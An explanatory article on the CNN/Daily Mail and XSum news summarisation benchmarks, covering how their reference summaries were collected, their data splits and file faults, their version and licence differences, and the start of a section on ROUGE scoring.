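# The CNN/Daily Mail and XSum summarisation benchmarks: what they measure and how instruction-tuned models are tested on them

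## What a summarisation benchmark is made of

Automatic summarisation is the task of turning a long text into a short one that keeps the main points. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization*, 2024). For the last decade, much of that work has relied on two collections of English news articles, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. Each holds more than 200,000 articles, and each article comes with a short text from the same web page that is treated as the correct summary. Researchers assembled CNN/Daily Mail in 2015 and 2016 and XSum in 2018 to train and score the summarising systems of the time, and people now test chat models on the same articles. *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still lists both among its summarisation benchmarks.

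A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing systems on equal terms. A summarisation benchmark has a set of articles, each with a reference summary that the dataset treats as correct. It also has a scoring rule, which turns a system's summary into a number, usually by comparing it with the reference. Finally, it has a protocol for getting summaries out of a system, which covers the input text, the request that goes with it, the maximum output length and the number of articles tested. The articles and references stay much the same from paper to paper because anyone can download them, but protocols vary a good deal, so two papers that both report a CNN/Daily Mail result may have measured rather different things.

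### Kinds of summary

Most of the vocabulary of the field describes how a summary relates to its article. Here is an invented news paragraph to try it on:

> A passenger ferry ran aground on a sandbank near Bergen early on Tuesday with 62 people on board. Lifeboat crews brought all of them ashore within three hours. Nobody was hurt. The operator blamed a faulty depth gauge and cancelled all sailings until Friday.

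The easiest way to summarise this is to copy the first and third sentences. The result is an extractive summary, made of words or sentences copied from the article. An abstractive summary uses its own wording, such as "All 62 people aboard a stranded ferry reached land safely, and sailings will stay suspended until Friday."

Copying is the easier method, as See, Liu and Manning (2017) point out in *Get To The Point*, because large chunks of the source keep their grammar and accuracy. But copied sentences also bring in unnecessary detail, and they can lose their meaning out of context. For example, a summary that copied only the second sentence of the ferry story would leave it unclear who "them" refers to. Only an abstractive summary can paraphrase, generalise or use outside knowledge. The difference is one of degree, since the abstractive example above still copies "62 people" and "until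 Friday" from the article.

Whether a summary copies or rewords the article is separate from whether it is right, and a summary can be right by being faithful, factual or both. It is faithful if the article supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true, whether or not the article contains it. The summary "A ferry ran aground near Bergen, Norway's second-largest city" is factual but not faithful, because the ferry story doesn't give Bergen's size. A summary that called Bergen "Norway's capital" would be neither. If the reporter miscounted and the ferry carried 64 people, a summary that repeats the article's figure of 62 is faithful but not factual.

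Real cases like the Bergen one are common in XSum. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The journalist's one-sentence summary correctly places the election in 2016, but the article does not give the year. Maynez and colleagues write that researchers have no consensus on whether a summary may contain true additions. They would accept additions that improve the summary, because human summarisers naturally draw on what they already know (a good sports report reflects an understanding of the game). The practical argument for the stricter standard is that a checker can judge faithfulness from the article alone, while judging factuality may take outside research.

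Scoring rules mostly count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "Nobody was hurt" contains three single words, or unigrams, two bigrams ("Nobody was" and "was hurt") and one trigram. A text of m words contains m − n + 1 n-grams, so the 17-word abstractive summary of the ferry story has 16 bigrams. Only two of them, "62 people" and "until Friday", also occur in the article. ROUGE, the usual scoring rule since the paper *ROUGE* (2004), counts the n-grams and other word sequences that a summary shares with its reference.

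### Where the pairs come from

The older way to get reference summaries was to pay people to write them. From 2001 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a yearly evaluation in which research groups summarised the same newswire stories. For the 2004 round, according to NIST's *DUC 2004* page, staff chose 50 clusters of about ten stories each, and assessors wrote a summary of at most 75 bytes (about the length of a headline) for every story and one of at most 665 bytes for every cluster. This method produces few examples. Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, counted 624 pairs of document and summary in the 2003 collection and 500 in the 2004 one, and judged both "too small to train large neural networks on". The baseline network that See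 and colleagues trained a year later had about 21.5 million adjustable parameters, far too many to set from a few hundred examples. Researchers therefore used collections of DUC's size mostly for testing, as Cheng and Lapata (2016) note in *Neural Summarization by Extracting Sentences and Words*. News websites could supply far more examples, because their journalists had already written short summaries of hundreds of thousands of stories. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, had just collected such stories from CNN and the Daily Mail to make reading-comprehension questions, and Cheng and Lapata adapted their script to gather summarisation data. However, DUC's assessors followed a common set of instructions and gave several reference summaries per story, whereas a scraped page usually has only one, which a journalist wrote for the site's readers.

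CNN/Daily Mail contains about 312,000 articles from the two news sites, each with the bullet-point highlights that the site displayed beside the story. Nallapati and colleagues joined each story's highlights into a single reference summary. The summaries average 53 words and the articles 766.

The Hugging Face page for the CNN/Daily Mail dataset includes an example article about an American tourist who died aboard the cruise ship Veendam, which has docked in Rio de Janeiro. Police tell a Brazilian news agency that forensic doctors are investigating. The ship's doctors say she was elderly and had diabetes and high blood pressure, and 86 other passengers had fallen ill earlier in the voyage. The reference summary has two sentences: "The elderly woman suffered from diabetes and hypertension, ship's doctors say", and another about the 86 earlier illnesses. Neither mentions that the woman died,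 probably because visitors to the CNN page could also see the headline. A system trained or scored on this pair is given only the article and those two sentences.

XSum contains 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence introduction written by a journalist, typically the article's author. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, separated that sentence from the rest of the article and used it as the reference summary. The references average 23 words and answer the question "What is the article about?"

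One XSum example is a news article about an accident on a beach near Lisbon. The article names the beach and cites the maritime authority as saying that a middle-aged man and a young girl died after they could not get out of the way of a plane. It adds that, according to other reports, the victims were sunbathing at the time, and that video showed a small recreational plane on the sand, apparently undamaged. The reference summary is that a man and a child died "after a light aircraft made an emergency landing" on a beach in Portugal. Writing it requires combining facts from several places in the article and rewording them, with "child" for "young girl" and the country in place of the beach's name, rather than copying any one sentence.

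### Training, validation and test

Both datasets are divided into three splits so that systems aren't scored on the examples they learned from. Developers use the training split (287,113 pairs for CNN/Daily Mail and 204,045 for XSum) to adjust a model's parameters. They use the validation split (13,368 and 11,332 pairs) to make decisions during development. See and colleagues, for instance, stopped training based on their model's error on the validation pairs. The test split (11,490 and 11,334 pairs) is held back until the end and used for the published results.

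How much of a split a study covers depends mostly on whether programs or people do the scoring. A program can score every summary, and *BLooP* (2026), which tests a way of steering language models towards bigrams from the article, uses all 11,490 CNN/Daily Mail test articles. Human raters are slow and expensive, so Maynez and colleagues sampled 500 XSum test articles because rating the full set was not feasible.

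### Three kinds of system

Studies on these datasets compare systems trained to summarise in different ways. Until about 2022 the strongest were fine-tuned summarisers, which are models that developers train further on the article-summary pairs of one dataset. The model receives an article and predicts the reference summary one word at a time, and training adjusts its parameters to make the journalist's next word more probable. After a few hundred thousand pairs, it writes summaries of the right length and in the house style without being told to. It also learns the references' flaws, because training treats every reference as correct.

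A base language model has been trained only to continue text, using a very large body of writing, so it summarises only when a summary is a plausible continuation of its input. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow written requests across many tasks, using worked examples, human feedback or both. Chat models are instruction-tuned.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) compares base, instruction-tuned and fine-tuned models, all now outdated. Given a CNN/Daily Mail article about a pink Hermès handbag on sale for £140,000, the base version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, wrote a passable paragraph but wrongly called the bag the most expensive in the world. It then added a stray question: "What is the main idea of the article?" The instruction-tuned version wrote a short, accurate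 summary and stopped. Across 100 articles, human raters gave the base model 3.50 out of 5 for relevance and the instruction-tuned model of the same size 4.60. An instruction-tuned model that Zhang and colleagues believed to be 500 times smaller scored 4.26, and Pegasus, a fine-tuned summariser, scored 4.38. In this comparison, instruction tuning mattered much more than size.

Those figures for the GPT-3 family are zero-shot results, meaning that the prompt held only the article and the request. In few-shot prompting, the user puts several worked examples, here five articles with their reference summaries, before the article to summarise. The examples show the model the pattern without changing its parameters. They raised the large base model's relevance score on CNN/Daily Mail from 3.50 to 4.34, because a base model can continue a pattern it is given. The large instruction-tuned model's score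 fell slightly, to 4.49.

The wording of the prompt is also part of the protocol. Zhang and colleagues asked for three sentences on CNN/Daily Mail and one on XSum, to match the references. The more recent *SCURank* (2026) gave nine instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, much the same prompt for CNN/Daily Mail: "Summarize the main content of the following news article in three sentences." For XSum, it also used a three-sentence prompt, with a total of 40 to 50 words, about twice the length of the average XSum reference. This suited the project's aim of producing training material for a smaller model that writes at that length, but the resulting summaries follow different instructions from the XSum references.

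## How CNN/Daily Mail was built from news highlights

CNN/Daily Mail was first built as a reading test for machines, and some of its oddities as a summarisation benchmark come from that original use. Hermann and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, wanted to train neural networks to answer questions about a document. Existing question collections were too small for training, as were DUC's summaries. They instead used the highlights on CNN and Daily Mail pages, which they turned into questions by hiding a name in each one.

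### Turning highlights into questions

Hermann and colleagues collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail. Their program looked for entities in each highlight, mostly names of people, places and organisations, and made a separate fill-in-the-blank question for each one by replacing it with a placeholder. For example, one Daily Mail story was about Jeremy Clarkson, a presenter of the BBC's *Top Gear*, allegedly hitting a producer. One of its questions was "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says", and the answer was Oisin Tymon. This produced about four questions per article, nearly 1.4 million in total.

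If the questions keep real names, a system can answer many of them without the article. Hermann and colleagues give the example of a Daily Mail headline, "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X". A simple model that had only learned which words tend to follow which in the Daily Mail would correctly fill in "cancer", because the newspaper writes about beating cancer so often.

To prevent this, they ran a coreference system over each article to work out which expressions referred to the same thing. They then replaced every entity with a marker, so that Clarkson became "ent212" wherever he appeared and Tymon became "ent193". They shuffled the markers each time a model loaded the example. Clarkson might be ent212 on one pass and ent40 on the next, so a model could not learn facts about him over the course of training and had to use the article to work out that X was ent193.

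They also dropped articles of more than 2,000 tokens (a token here is a word or a punctuation mark), which is why the summarisation benchmark has no very long articles. They dropped any question whose answer did not appear in the article but left the highlights unchanged, so a highlight that named something the article never mentions could still end up in a reference summary later.

Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, checked 100 of the CNN questions by hand. They judged 17 to be ambiguous or too hard for a person to answer with confidence, and found serious coreference errors in another 8. In one of those, the program had given a student fraternity different markers in the article and the question. Most of the rest were fairly easy. In 54 cases the answer was next to words that matched the question or in a single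 sentence that the question paraphrased, and only 2 cases needed information from several sentences. About a year after the task was introduced, their own network answered 73.6% of the CNN questions and 76.6% of the Daily Mail ones correctly, which they thought was close to the ceiling.

### Turning questions back into summaries

Nallapati and colleagues wanted training data with summaries of several sentences, because the large collections then used for abstractive summarisation had one-sentence summaries. They modified the DeepMind script slightly to restore all of a story's highlights in their original order, and treated each highlight as a sentence. The resulting summaries averaged 3.72 sentences, for articles of about 30 sentences. Nobody edited the highlights to make them read as continuous text.

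They released the data in two versions, one with the real names and one with numbered markers, and ran their own experiments on the marker version to keep the vocabulary small. Summarising networks of the time usually picked each output word from a fixed list, in this case 60,000 words long, and could not produce a name that was not on it. The markers replaced every obscure name with a token such as "entity5", which the network had seen in thousands of other articles.

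The resulting text is hard for a person to read. One of the paper's examples is a story about a director leaving what is plainly the *Wonder Woman* film. In the reference summary, "entity5" is no longer going to direct "entity9". The last highlight is "movie is currently set for 0000", because the script also replaced every digit with a zero.

See and colleagues went back to real names in 2017. Their network could copy words directly from the article, including words not on its list, so it did not need the markers. They thought the original text was the better problem because it required no such preparation. The markers had hidden the difficulty of producing names that were not on a model's list. Their comparison model, which could not copy, began its summary of a story about Nigeria's new president with "UNK UNK says", using a stand-in for unknown words in place of "Muhammadu Buhari". The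 copying model wrote the name correctly. See published the code for the real-name version, which the standard software libraries now distribute.

### Why scores on the two versions are not comparable

For a while, the same results tables included systems tested on anonymised text and systems tested on text with real names. This was a mistake, because ROUGE tends to be higher with real names. See and colleagues suggest that this is because many names are several words long. Suppose the reference is "Muhammadu Buhari vows to tackle corruption" and the system summary is "Muhammadu Buhari plans to fight corruption". They share four of their six words (67%) and one of their five bigrams (20%), which is the name itself. If "entity0" replaces the name, they share three of five words (60%) and no bigrams, although the summary is no worse.

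The gain from using real names varies a lot between systems, so one can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. See and colleagues made a similar correction. Their best model beat Nallapati and colleagues' by about 4 points on each ROUGE score, and they estimated the true advantage as at least 2 points, based on how much the lead baseline gains from real names. The table below shows the gain for three systems. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared bigrams and ROUGE-L measures the longest shared sequence, all out of 100.

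| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Source of the real-name score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead baseline (first three sentences) | +1.1 | +2.0 | +1.1 | See and colleagues |
| An abstractive model, trained once on each version | +0.2 | +1.9 | +0.1 | Kryściński and colleagues |
| SummaRuNNer, an extractive model | +2.2 | +3.1 | +3.0 | Bi and colleagues |

The middle row comes from *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, in which Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues (2018) trained and tested on both versions because other people's results were split between them. The comparison in the last row is less direct because Bi, Jha and colleagues (2020) re-ran SummaRuNNer themselves for *AREDSUM*, so some of the improvement may come from their training run rather than from the names.

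Their re-run also shows how the mix-up distorted rankings. A 2018 paper introduced an extractive system called NeuSum and reported that it outperformed SummaRuNNer, but Bi and colleagues point out that the SummaRuNNer scores in that comparison came from the version with markers. On real names, SummaRuNNer gets 41.84 on ROUGE-1 and NeuSum gets 41.59, so the two are about level.

Another source of confusion was that some systems used both newspapers and others only the Daily Mail, as Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) note in *NEWSROOM*. Two papers could therefore cite the same dataset but differ in both the names and the articles. This mostly affects results from 2016 to 2018, and anyone quoting a score from those years should check which data it comes from.

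### Counts, dates and lengths

Hermann and colleagues split the articles by date. The CNN articles start in April 2007 and the Daily Mail ones in June 2010, and both run to the end of April 2015. Articles published in March 2015 are validation data, those published in April 2015 are test data, and the rest are training data.

| Articles | CNN | Daily Mail | Both | CNN's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
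| Training (to February 2015) | 90,266 | 196,961 | 287,227 | 31% |
| Validation (March 2015) | 1,220 | 12,148 | 13,368 | 9% |
| Test (April 2015) | 1,093 | 10,397 | 11,490 | 10% |

A split by date has the advantage that two reports of the same event rarely fall on opposite sides of it. It also means that the whole test set comes from a single month, April 2015, and that the mix of sources differs between training and test. The Daily Mail supplied about 3,500 articles a month on average over the training period but more than 10,000 in April 2015, so it accounts for around two thirds of the training articles and nine tenths of the test articles. CNN/Daily Mail scores therefore mostly reflect how well a model summarises Daily Mail articles.

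The published sizes of the dataset differ slightly:

| Source | Training | Validation | Test | Mean article length | Mean summary length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermann and colleagues | 287,227 | 13,368 | 11,490 | 762 tokens (CNN), 813 (Daily Mail) | – |
| Nallapati and colleagues | 286,817 | 13,368 | 11,487 | 766 words | 53 words |
| See and colleagues | 287,226 | 13,368 | 11,490 | 781 tokens | 56 tokens |
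| Hugging Face | 287,113 | 13,368 | 11,490 | 781 tokens | 56 tokens |

The figure of 287,113 is the easiest to explain. In the notes to her processing code, *cnn dailymail* on GitHub, See warns that 114 of the stories have no article text and says that her model's code now discards them. Subtracting 114 from 287,227 gives 287,113, and since the validation and test counts don't change, all the empty stories must have been in the training data. See and colleagues' paper gives a count of 287,226, which is too high for the empty stories to have been removed, so they were probably still there when the team trained its models. That count is also one short of the original total, and I can't find the reason in any of these papers. Later authors copied it, including Bi and colleagues in 2020.

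Nallapati and colleagues' version has 410 fewer training articles and 3 fewer test articles than the original, probably because of how people had to get the data. DeepMind released a script, *rc data*, which downloads each article from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. According to its instructions, some addresses may be unavailable, so two people who ran it at different times could easily get slightly different collections. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University put finished copies online for this reason, and See's code starts from those. These differences are too small to matter for scores.

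The small difference in summary length may simply come from added full stops. See's code adds one to any line that lacks it, and the tokenizer counts each full stop as a token. One extra token for each of three or four highlights would raise the length from 53 to about 56 tokens.

### The copies in use now

Most people now get the dataset through a software library, usually from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. All three versions there (1.0.0, 2.0.0 and 3.0.0) have real names, although the dataset card, the page that documents the data, wrongly lists only 3.0.0 as having them. The loading script, Hugging Face's *cnn dailymail*, has no step that replaces names in any version. The card also gives each split the same size in all three versions, down to the byte, which would be very unlikely if two of them had short markers in place of names.

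The version numbers reflect changes in formatting. In the TensorFlow catalogue, version 2.0.0 puts each highlight on its own line, which makes sentence-level ROUGE easier to compute, and 3.0.0 keeps the original capital letters, which See's code had converted to lower case. TensorFlow's numbering continues to 3.4.0, and one later addition is a publisher field, which lets testers score the CNN and Daily Mail articles separately.

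The dataset's licence is unclear. The Hugging Face card lists Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, for version 1.0.0, while a TensorFlow page for the same Hugging Face data, *cnn_dailymail*, lists "No known license". The articles belong to their publishers. On its page for *CNN Stories*, another dataset made from the same CNN articles, Microsoft Research writes that Microsoft uses them with CNN's permission and that CNN does not waive its ownership. An Apache licence can cover the code that collects the articles, but it is hard to see how it could cover the articles themselves.

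Under known limitations, the card mentions that news articles put most of the important information in the first third. It also cites Chen and colleagues' 25 bad questions out of 100, but that is a fault in the question-answering task and reveals little about the summaries. Picture captions mixed in with the article text do affect summaries, but they are mentioned only in a comment in the loading script. Many captions have no full stop and used to run into the next sentence, so the code adds one but leaves the captions in. A test article about the tennis player Andy Murray is interrupted by what are clearly descriptions of photographs, with Murray throwing his sweatband into the crowd and then shaking hands with his opponent. Some captions also repeat the news. A story about the rugby player Francis Saili opens with his two-year deal at Munster and repeats it a few sentences later, apparently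 in a caption, so a system that copies sentences has two chances to find it.

### What happens when bullets become a paragraph

The reference summaries are the more serious problem. As in the cruise-ship example, the highlights can leave out what a visitor to the page could already see. They also don't always connect when joined, because each one makes a separate point.

Zhang and colleagues print the reference summary for an article about a £140,000 Hermès handbag. It begins "Rare tote is so exclusive that it can't even be brought in store", then discusses the bag as an investment, and ends by saying that Kim Kardashian and Victoria Beckham are fans of Hermes. The brand is the final word, with nothing connecting it to the tote, and the price does not appear. Zhang and colleagues also hired freelance writers to summarise some of the articles. The writer who took this one used much of the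 same material, including the brand, the investment and the famous customers. But that summary starts with Hermes, then introduces "their new £140,000 handbag", and mentions the celebrities as buyers of the same line of bags, so it makes sense to someone who has never seen the page.

The reference for the Murray article has a similar problem with names. Its three highlights refer in turn to "british no 1", "andy murray" and "third seed", and a reader who doesn't follow tennis has to guess that these are the same man. The highlights for a CNN story about a shooting in Boston, which Kryściński and colleagues print, are hard to follow because of the order of events. The first has a police officer leaving hospital, and readers don't learn that he was shot in the face until the third. Other highlights were written to get people to read the story rather than to inform them, such as one quoted by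 See and colleagues, "more questions than answers emerge in controversial s.c. police shooting".

Many references are clear. One example is the summary that Grusky and colleagues chose from CNN/Daily Mail as typical on their measures of copying and length. Its first highlight says that eight Al Jazeera journalists are on an Egyptian charge sheet, and the later ones refer back to "the eight". How well the highlights fit together seems to depend on whether the journalist wrote them as a sequence.

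Incoherent references affect training more directly than they affect ROUGE. A fine-tuned summariser learns the disconnected style along with the references' other flaws, whereas sentence order barely affects ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. Zhang and colleagues' raters found the references less coherent than the summaries from most of the models. Showing the highlights as a list would be fairer to the journalists, and the line breaks in the current versions make that possible. This would not fully solve the problem, because the dataset has no field for the headline.

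## How XSum was built from the opening sentences of BBC articles

Most of the coherence problems in CNN/Daily Mail came from joining separate highlights into one text. XSum largely avoids them because each of its references is normally one complete sentence by one journalist. Narayan and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, built XSum mainly because they thought the existing datasets favoured systems that copy sentences from the article, and they wanted a task where copying would fail. They called this task extreme summarisation, which means writing one sentence that answers the question "What is the article about?"

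### Collecting the pairs

BBC news pages of the time usually opened with an introductory sentence, often in bold. The HTML gave this sentence its own class, "story-body_introduction", so a program could find it without analysing the text. Narayan and colleagues collected articles from the Wayback Machine, covering 2010 to 2017 and subjects from politics and business to sport and weather. They removed the introductory sentence from each article and used it as the reference summary. XSum is also part of GEM, a collection of text-generation benchmarks. GEM's data card for XSum describes the task as predicting an article's first sentence from the rest, which is probably the most accurate short description. The card also lists the data as "not validated" and "not filtered".

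XSum articles average 431 words in about 20 sentences, and the references average 23 words. By the same count, CNN articles average 761 words with 46-word summaries, and Daily Mail articles average 653 words with 55-word summaries. The average XSum reference is therefore 5.4% as long as the average article, against 6.0% for CNN and 8.4% for the Daily Mail, so the word "extreme" slightly overstates the compression. *XL-Sum* (Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2021) found no real difference in compression between XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, with summaries in both about 90% shorter than their articles. XSum is harder mainly because its references use different words from the article. About 83% of their bigrams do not appear in the article, against 54% for the other two sources.

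### A random split

CNN/Daily Mail's test articles come from the last month of the collection. Narayan and colleagues instead divided XSum at random, using the identifier in each article's web address, with 90% of the articles for training and 5% each for validation and testing. *Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation* (2022) counts the articles by year. The table below gives each period's share of each split.

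| Year of publication | Training | Validation | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009–2014 | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| 2015 | 24% | 25% | 24% |
| 2016 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 2017 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Each split has nearly the same mix of years, so an XSum score doesn't depend on one month's news. But one report can be in the training set and another report of the same trial or football match in the test set. A fine-tuned summariser may then have learned facts about a test story from its training articles, including facts that the test article stated only in its removed first sentence.

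A random split also can't show how well a system summarises news published after its training data, so other researchers have built later test sets. *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets* (2021) added articles about Covid-19, which XSum predates, and *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (2023) extended the BBC collection to 2022.

### Summary or opening line?

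Narayan and colleagues argue that a headline is meant to get people to read the story, whereas the introductory sentence they use as a reference pulls together information from different parts of it. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata also compare XSum with Newsroom, which Grusky and colleagues built from 38 news publications, in a longer paper, *What is this Article about?* (2019). Newsroom's summaries come from a description field in each page's code, which readers don't see. Many only indicate the article's subject, while the BBC sentences give the main facts to someone about to read the article.

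Ehud Reiter, a researcher in text generation, argues in *Summarisation datasets should contain summaries!* (2022) that these sentences are what journalists call leads, not summaries. A lead is an integral part of the article and is partly there to keep people reading. Reiter thinks people who train systems on XSum should say that they are generating lead sentences.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Many of the opening sentences do summarise their articles, such as the one about the plane on the Portuguese beach. But a journalist writes the second sentence of a story for someone who has just read the first, and a system working from XSum isn't shown that first sentence.

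### What the article loses

News stories put the who, what, where and when at the top, and the rest of the story often doesn't repeat them. With its first sentence removed, even the beach article that Narayan and colleagues chose to illustrate the dataset starts with "Authorities said the incident took place", before the reader knows what the incident was. Later sentences in that article explain it, but in many other articles the missing details never appear.

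Two Hugging Face users, ardula99 and mattgwwalker, collected examples in a discussion thread called *Summaries contain information not contained in the original doc*. One article starts with "The crash happened about 07:20 GMT" at a road junction in Essex, then describes the injuries of a man in his 20s. According to the reference summary, an unmarked police car on an emergency call had hit a jogger, but the remaining text mentions neither the jogger nor the car. The only hint of police involvement is that the IPCC, then the police complaints body for England and Wales, had taken over the investigation.

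Sports stories in particular lose names when the opening sentence is removed. An article about an Olympic boxing final refers to the winner only as "Dusmatov, 23", while the reference calls him Hasanboy Dusmatov of Uzbekistan. An article about a rugby transfer mentions "the 24-year-old", "Ben", "the north London side" and "The Exiles", while the reference says that Ben Ransom has joined London Irish from Saracens. Someone who follows rugby could identify both clubs from their nicknames and location, but would have to know the player already to supply his surname. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) includes a similar article about the cyclist Katie Archibald, which omits her first name and the city where she won, Paris.

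Reiter's example is the first row of the dataset on Hugging Face. The reference summary attributes flooding in southern Scotland to Storm Frank, which the dataset's version of the article never mentions. Reiter points out that the journalist did not invent this detail. The original article named the storm in a sentence that the program that built the dataset removed.

Some XSum references add nothing to the text that remains after the opening sentence is removed, such as the one for a story about two prisoners grabbing officers' keys. These seem to be the minority. In *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization* (Suhara and Alikaniotis, 2024), annotators judged that they could write only 30% of XSum references entirely from the article, compared with 88% for CNN/Daily Mail.

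As a result, XSum can reward systems for guessing details that are missing from the text. A careful system given the Essex article would write that a man was seriously hurt in a crash, which would be a good summary of the text it had but wouldn't match the reference.

### Cut articles in training, whole articles in use

Models trained on XSum are trained only on articles with the opening sentence removed, but someone who wants a news story summarised will usually paste in all of it. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, encountered this mismatch when they compared three systems on 100 BBC articles from 2022. One was BRIO, a fine-tuned summariser with the best published results on both benchmarks at the time. The version trained on XSum produced very poor output for about 30% of the complete articles. For a story about another delay to the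 Strule Shared Education Campus in Northern Ireland, it wrote "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus".

That looks like a picture credit, and the training data may explain it. Guo and colleagues note that the first line of a BBC article sometimes holds the author's name or the date instead of a summary. In those cases, the program would have stored that line as the reference summary and left the real opening sentence in the article. A model trained on such pairs could learn to produce a byline, date or similar text when an article still has its opening sentence. Goyal and colleagues blame only the general mismatch between training and use.

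They tried two repairs. BRIO keeps ten candidate summaries while it generates, so they first looked for a better one among the others. If there wasn't one, they deleted the article's first sentence and ran the model again. This matched the conditions of its training but often produced factual errors. For the Strule story, the final summary was sensible and gave the new opening date of September 2026.

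Fine-tuned summarisers like BRIO are no longer the strongest systems, but comparisons with them still depend on whether the input includes the article's opening sentence. Whole articles put a model trained on XSum at a disadvantage. XSum's own inputs, which omit that sentence, put a chat model at a disadvantage because it hasn't been trained to reconstruct a BBC opening line and gets no credit for leaving out details missing from the input.

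### Faults in the files

Besides missing their first sentence, some of the articles contain stray text from the web page. Each original XSum file has four fields: the web address, the title, the first sentence and the rest of the body. The body often includes the text of the page's sharing buttons. Hugging Face's loading script ignores the title and removes lines that exactly match a list of eleven, including "Facebook", "Copy this link" and "Share this with". Other page text stays in. The boxing article, for example, starts with "Media playback is not supported on this device".

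Some articles have almost nothing left after this cleaning. In another Hugging Face thread, *This data is broken???*, a user complained about summaries of one to three words, and others then found worse cases. One reference summary, about children's services in Birmingham, is paired with an empty article because the body field contained only sharing buttons. Another, about a new statue of a sailor who won the Victoria Cross, is paired with a timestamp, one sentence about the Zeebrugge raid and "BBC London reporter Sarah Harris reports", so the page was probably a video with a caption. The maintainers of the Hugging Face copy traced the empty article to the original data in January 2023 and told users to contact the dataset's creators.

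Zhang and colleagues met the same problem when they chose worked examples for few-shot prompts. They wanted training articles of 50 to 150 tokens, so that five would fit in the prompt. Random sampling from XSum sometimes gave them articles that preprocessing had made unreadable, so they picked the examples by hand. The length limit probably made such articles more common in the sample, because the text left from video pages is short. Anyone who samples short XSum articles automatically should read them before using them.

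### Versions and licences

Most people use version 1.2.0 on Hugging Face, which has the original 226,711 pairs. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "xsum"* lists the licence as "unknown" and has only the placeholder "More Information Needed" under known limitations, so a user would learn about the empty articles only from the discussion threads.

TensorFlow's copy requires users to download the pages again with the Edinburgh group's scripts. It has 226,183 pairs, 528 fewer than the original, and 33 of the missing pairs are from the test set. This difference is too small to affect scores much.

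GEM's copy differs more from the original. According to *The GEM Benchmark* (2021), its developers trained a classifier on 500 pairs that people had rated for faithfulness, then kept only the XSum pairs that the classifier scored as more than 80% likely to be faithful. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which uses this copy, puts the filtered training set at about 23,000 pairs, or 11% of the original, though GEM's own card still lists the full 204,045. A study that reports XSum results through GEM may therefore have used a much smaller and cleaner dataset than one that used the standard copy.

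GEM's card lists XSum under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-SA 4.0), while *Time-aware Prompting for Text Generation* lists the MIT License. The MIT License probably covers only the code, as with the Apache licence on CNN/Daily Mail.

### XL-Sum

Hasan and colleagues used the same idea to build XL-Sum, a multilingual dataset. The BBC publishes news in dozens of languages with a similar page layout, so one program could collect articles from all of its sites. The first release had 1,005,292 pairs in 44 languages, counting Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin script as two. The number of pairs per language ranged from 301,444 in English to 1,101 in Scottish Gaelic. A newer version adds Traditional Chinese and has larger test sets, according to *Optimizing Abstractive Summarization With Fine-Tuned PEGASUS* (2026).

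XL-Sum still removes the summary from the article, but Hasan and colleagues chose what to remove more carefully. They had also found author names and dates in the first line of many articles, so they instead used one of the first two paragraphs if at least 95% of its text was bold or a link. The remaining article had to be at least twice as long as the summary, which rules out empty articles like the Birmingham one.

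XL-Sum paid annotators to check about 250 article-summary pairs in each of ten languages, with XSum and CNN/Daily Mail for comparison. The summary conveyed what the article was about in 99.7% of the English XL-Sum pairs and 92% of the XSum pairs. But 37% of the English XL-Sum summaries and 72% of the XSum summaries contained information that the annotators couldn't infer from the article. In XL-Sum, more than three quarters of these cases involved small additions such as first names, job titles or the full form of an acronym. For example, one summary had "President-elect Joe Biden" although the article never gave his first name.

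Guo and colleagues, however, ran three automatic checkers of factual consistency over the references and found no significant improvement from XSum to XL-Sum. CNN/Daily Mail scored much higher, which they attributed to its references copying more. The scores are therefore a weak guide to the difference between XSum and XL-Sum, which reword about equally often. The annotators' judgements are better evidence that choosing the sentence more carefully helped.

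XSum and XL-Sum both contain English BBC news, so some XSum test articles may also be in XL-Sum's training data. Anyone who trains a model on XL-Sum and tests it on XSum should check for duplicates first.

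## How ROUGE scores a summary and where it misleads

ROUGE stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. "Gisting" means summarising, and the program is an "understudy" because it stands in for human raters. Chin-Yew Lin of the University of Southern California released it because rating summaries by hand took too long. In *ROUGE*, Lin estimates that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC) would take more than 3,000 hours.

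ROUGE compares a system's summary with the reference summary and doesn't use the article, so a true detail from the article raises the score only if the reference states it in the same words. An invented detail lowers the score no more than a true one that the journalist left out of the reference.

### Precision, recall and F1

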